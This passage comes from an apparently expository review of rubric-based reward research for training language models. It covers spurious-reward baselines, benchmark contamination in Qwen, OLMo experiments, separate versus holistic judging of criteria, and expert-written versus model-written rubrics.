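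Researchers still disagree about the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to test problems in the model's original training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including this one, underestimated how well the models performed before training, which would make any training look more effective. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation, and Gupta and Joshi note that it found gains in other model families too.

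Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found the effect outside Qwen. They trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of its development and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. With random rewards, one version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was 4.5 points. An earlier version, trained on the same responses and rewards, never exceeded 9.5%. They conclude that random updates sometimes bring out an ability that a model already has but doesn't use reliably. Results varied so widely between runs that a single run, which is all many rubric studies report, may be misleading.

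Comparisons with an untrained Qwen model, including Surge AI's run on ComplexConstraints and Rao and Callison-Burch's on AdvancedIF, call for the most caution. The same problem affects Gunjal and colleagues' GPQA gain over the untrained model, since GPQA tests reasoning. Their gain over the overall-score control is safer, because both runs had the same chance to bring out existing abilities. The checklist experiment is safer still. Its overall-score control made the policy worse on four of the five tests, all but Arena-Hard, and it used DPO, which doesn't have GRPO's clipping.

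Even a well-controlled gain may not carry over to other model families. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found steadier progress with rubrics than with two other rewards, but again with Qwen2.5-7B. RIFL used a Llama model, which makes a spurious gain less likely. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* also used a Llama model, with criteria derived from scientific documents. It reports gains on four reasoning tests, but compares the trained model only with the untrained one.

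*Spurious Rewards*, presented at ICML 2026, recommended running such a baseline as a routine check. For a rubric, a developer could shuffle the rewards within each group of responses. The policy would receive the same reward values, but they would carry no information about which response was better. If its AdvancedIF score still rose by several points, the criteria could not have caused that part of the gain.

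### Separate criteria and human authors

There is fairly good evidence that a grader gives more useful rewards when it has criteria written for the prompt, but the evidence on whether it should judge each criterion separately is much weaker. Gunjal and colleagues' best reward came from a grader that read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a sum of separate verdicts lowered a measure of medical appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Scoring the same criteria as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss.

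Motwani and colleagues give an informal argument for separate judgements. Suppose two responses differ in quality by Δ on one criterion, and that criterion has a weight of α in the overall verdict. If the chance of preferring a response follows a logistic curve, the information that one comparison provides about Δ is

$$I_{\text{separate}}=\beta^2p(1-p)\qquad\qquad I_{\text{overall}}=\alpha^2\beta^2q(1-q)$$

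where β is the judge's sensitivity to differences, and p and q are the chances of preferring the first response on that criterion and overall. With seven equally important criteria, α is 1/7. If p and q are similar, an overall verdict provides only 1/49 as much information about the criterion. But this assumes that the judge is equally sensitive in both cases and that the criteria cover what matters.

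In tests, judges are not consistently more accurate when they split an answer into claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four judges were 7 to 16 points more accurate on one dataset when they assessed the answer as a whole. On another dataset, splitting was at least as accurate. A judge that checks only the claims in an answer can overlook what is missing. A rubric that lists the requirements reduces this risk. Chen and colleagues also conclude in their survey that decomposition is not always better.

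Models wrote the criteria in nearly all of these comparisons. The main exception is a run by Gunjal and colleagues in which physicians wrote the rubrics. It beat a run rewarded with an overall rating by about 11 points, but model-written rubrics did about as well.

None of these studies compares expert-written criteria with a reward model trained on the same experts' preferences. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of expert time. If writing a rubric takes 20 minutes and comparing two responses takes 5, each rubric should be matched with four preference labels. Training one policy on each kind of data would show which is the better use of an expert's time.
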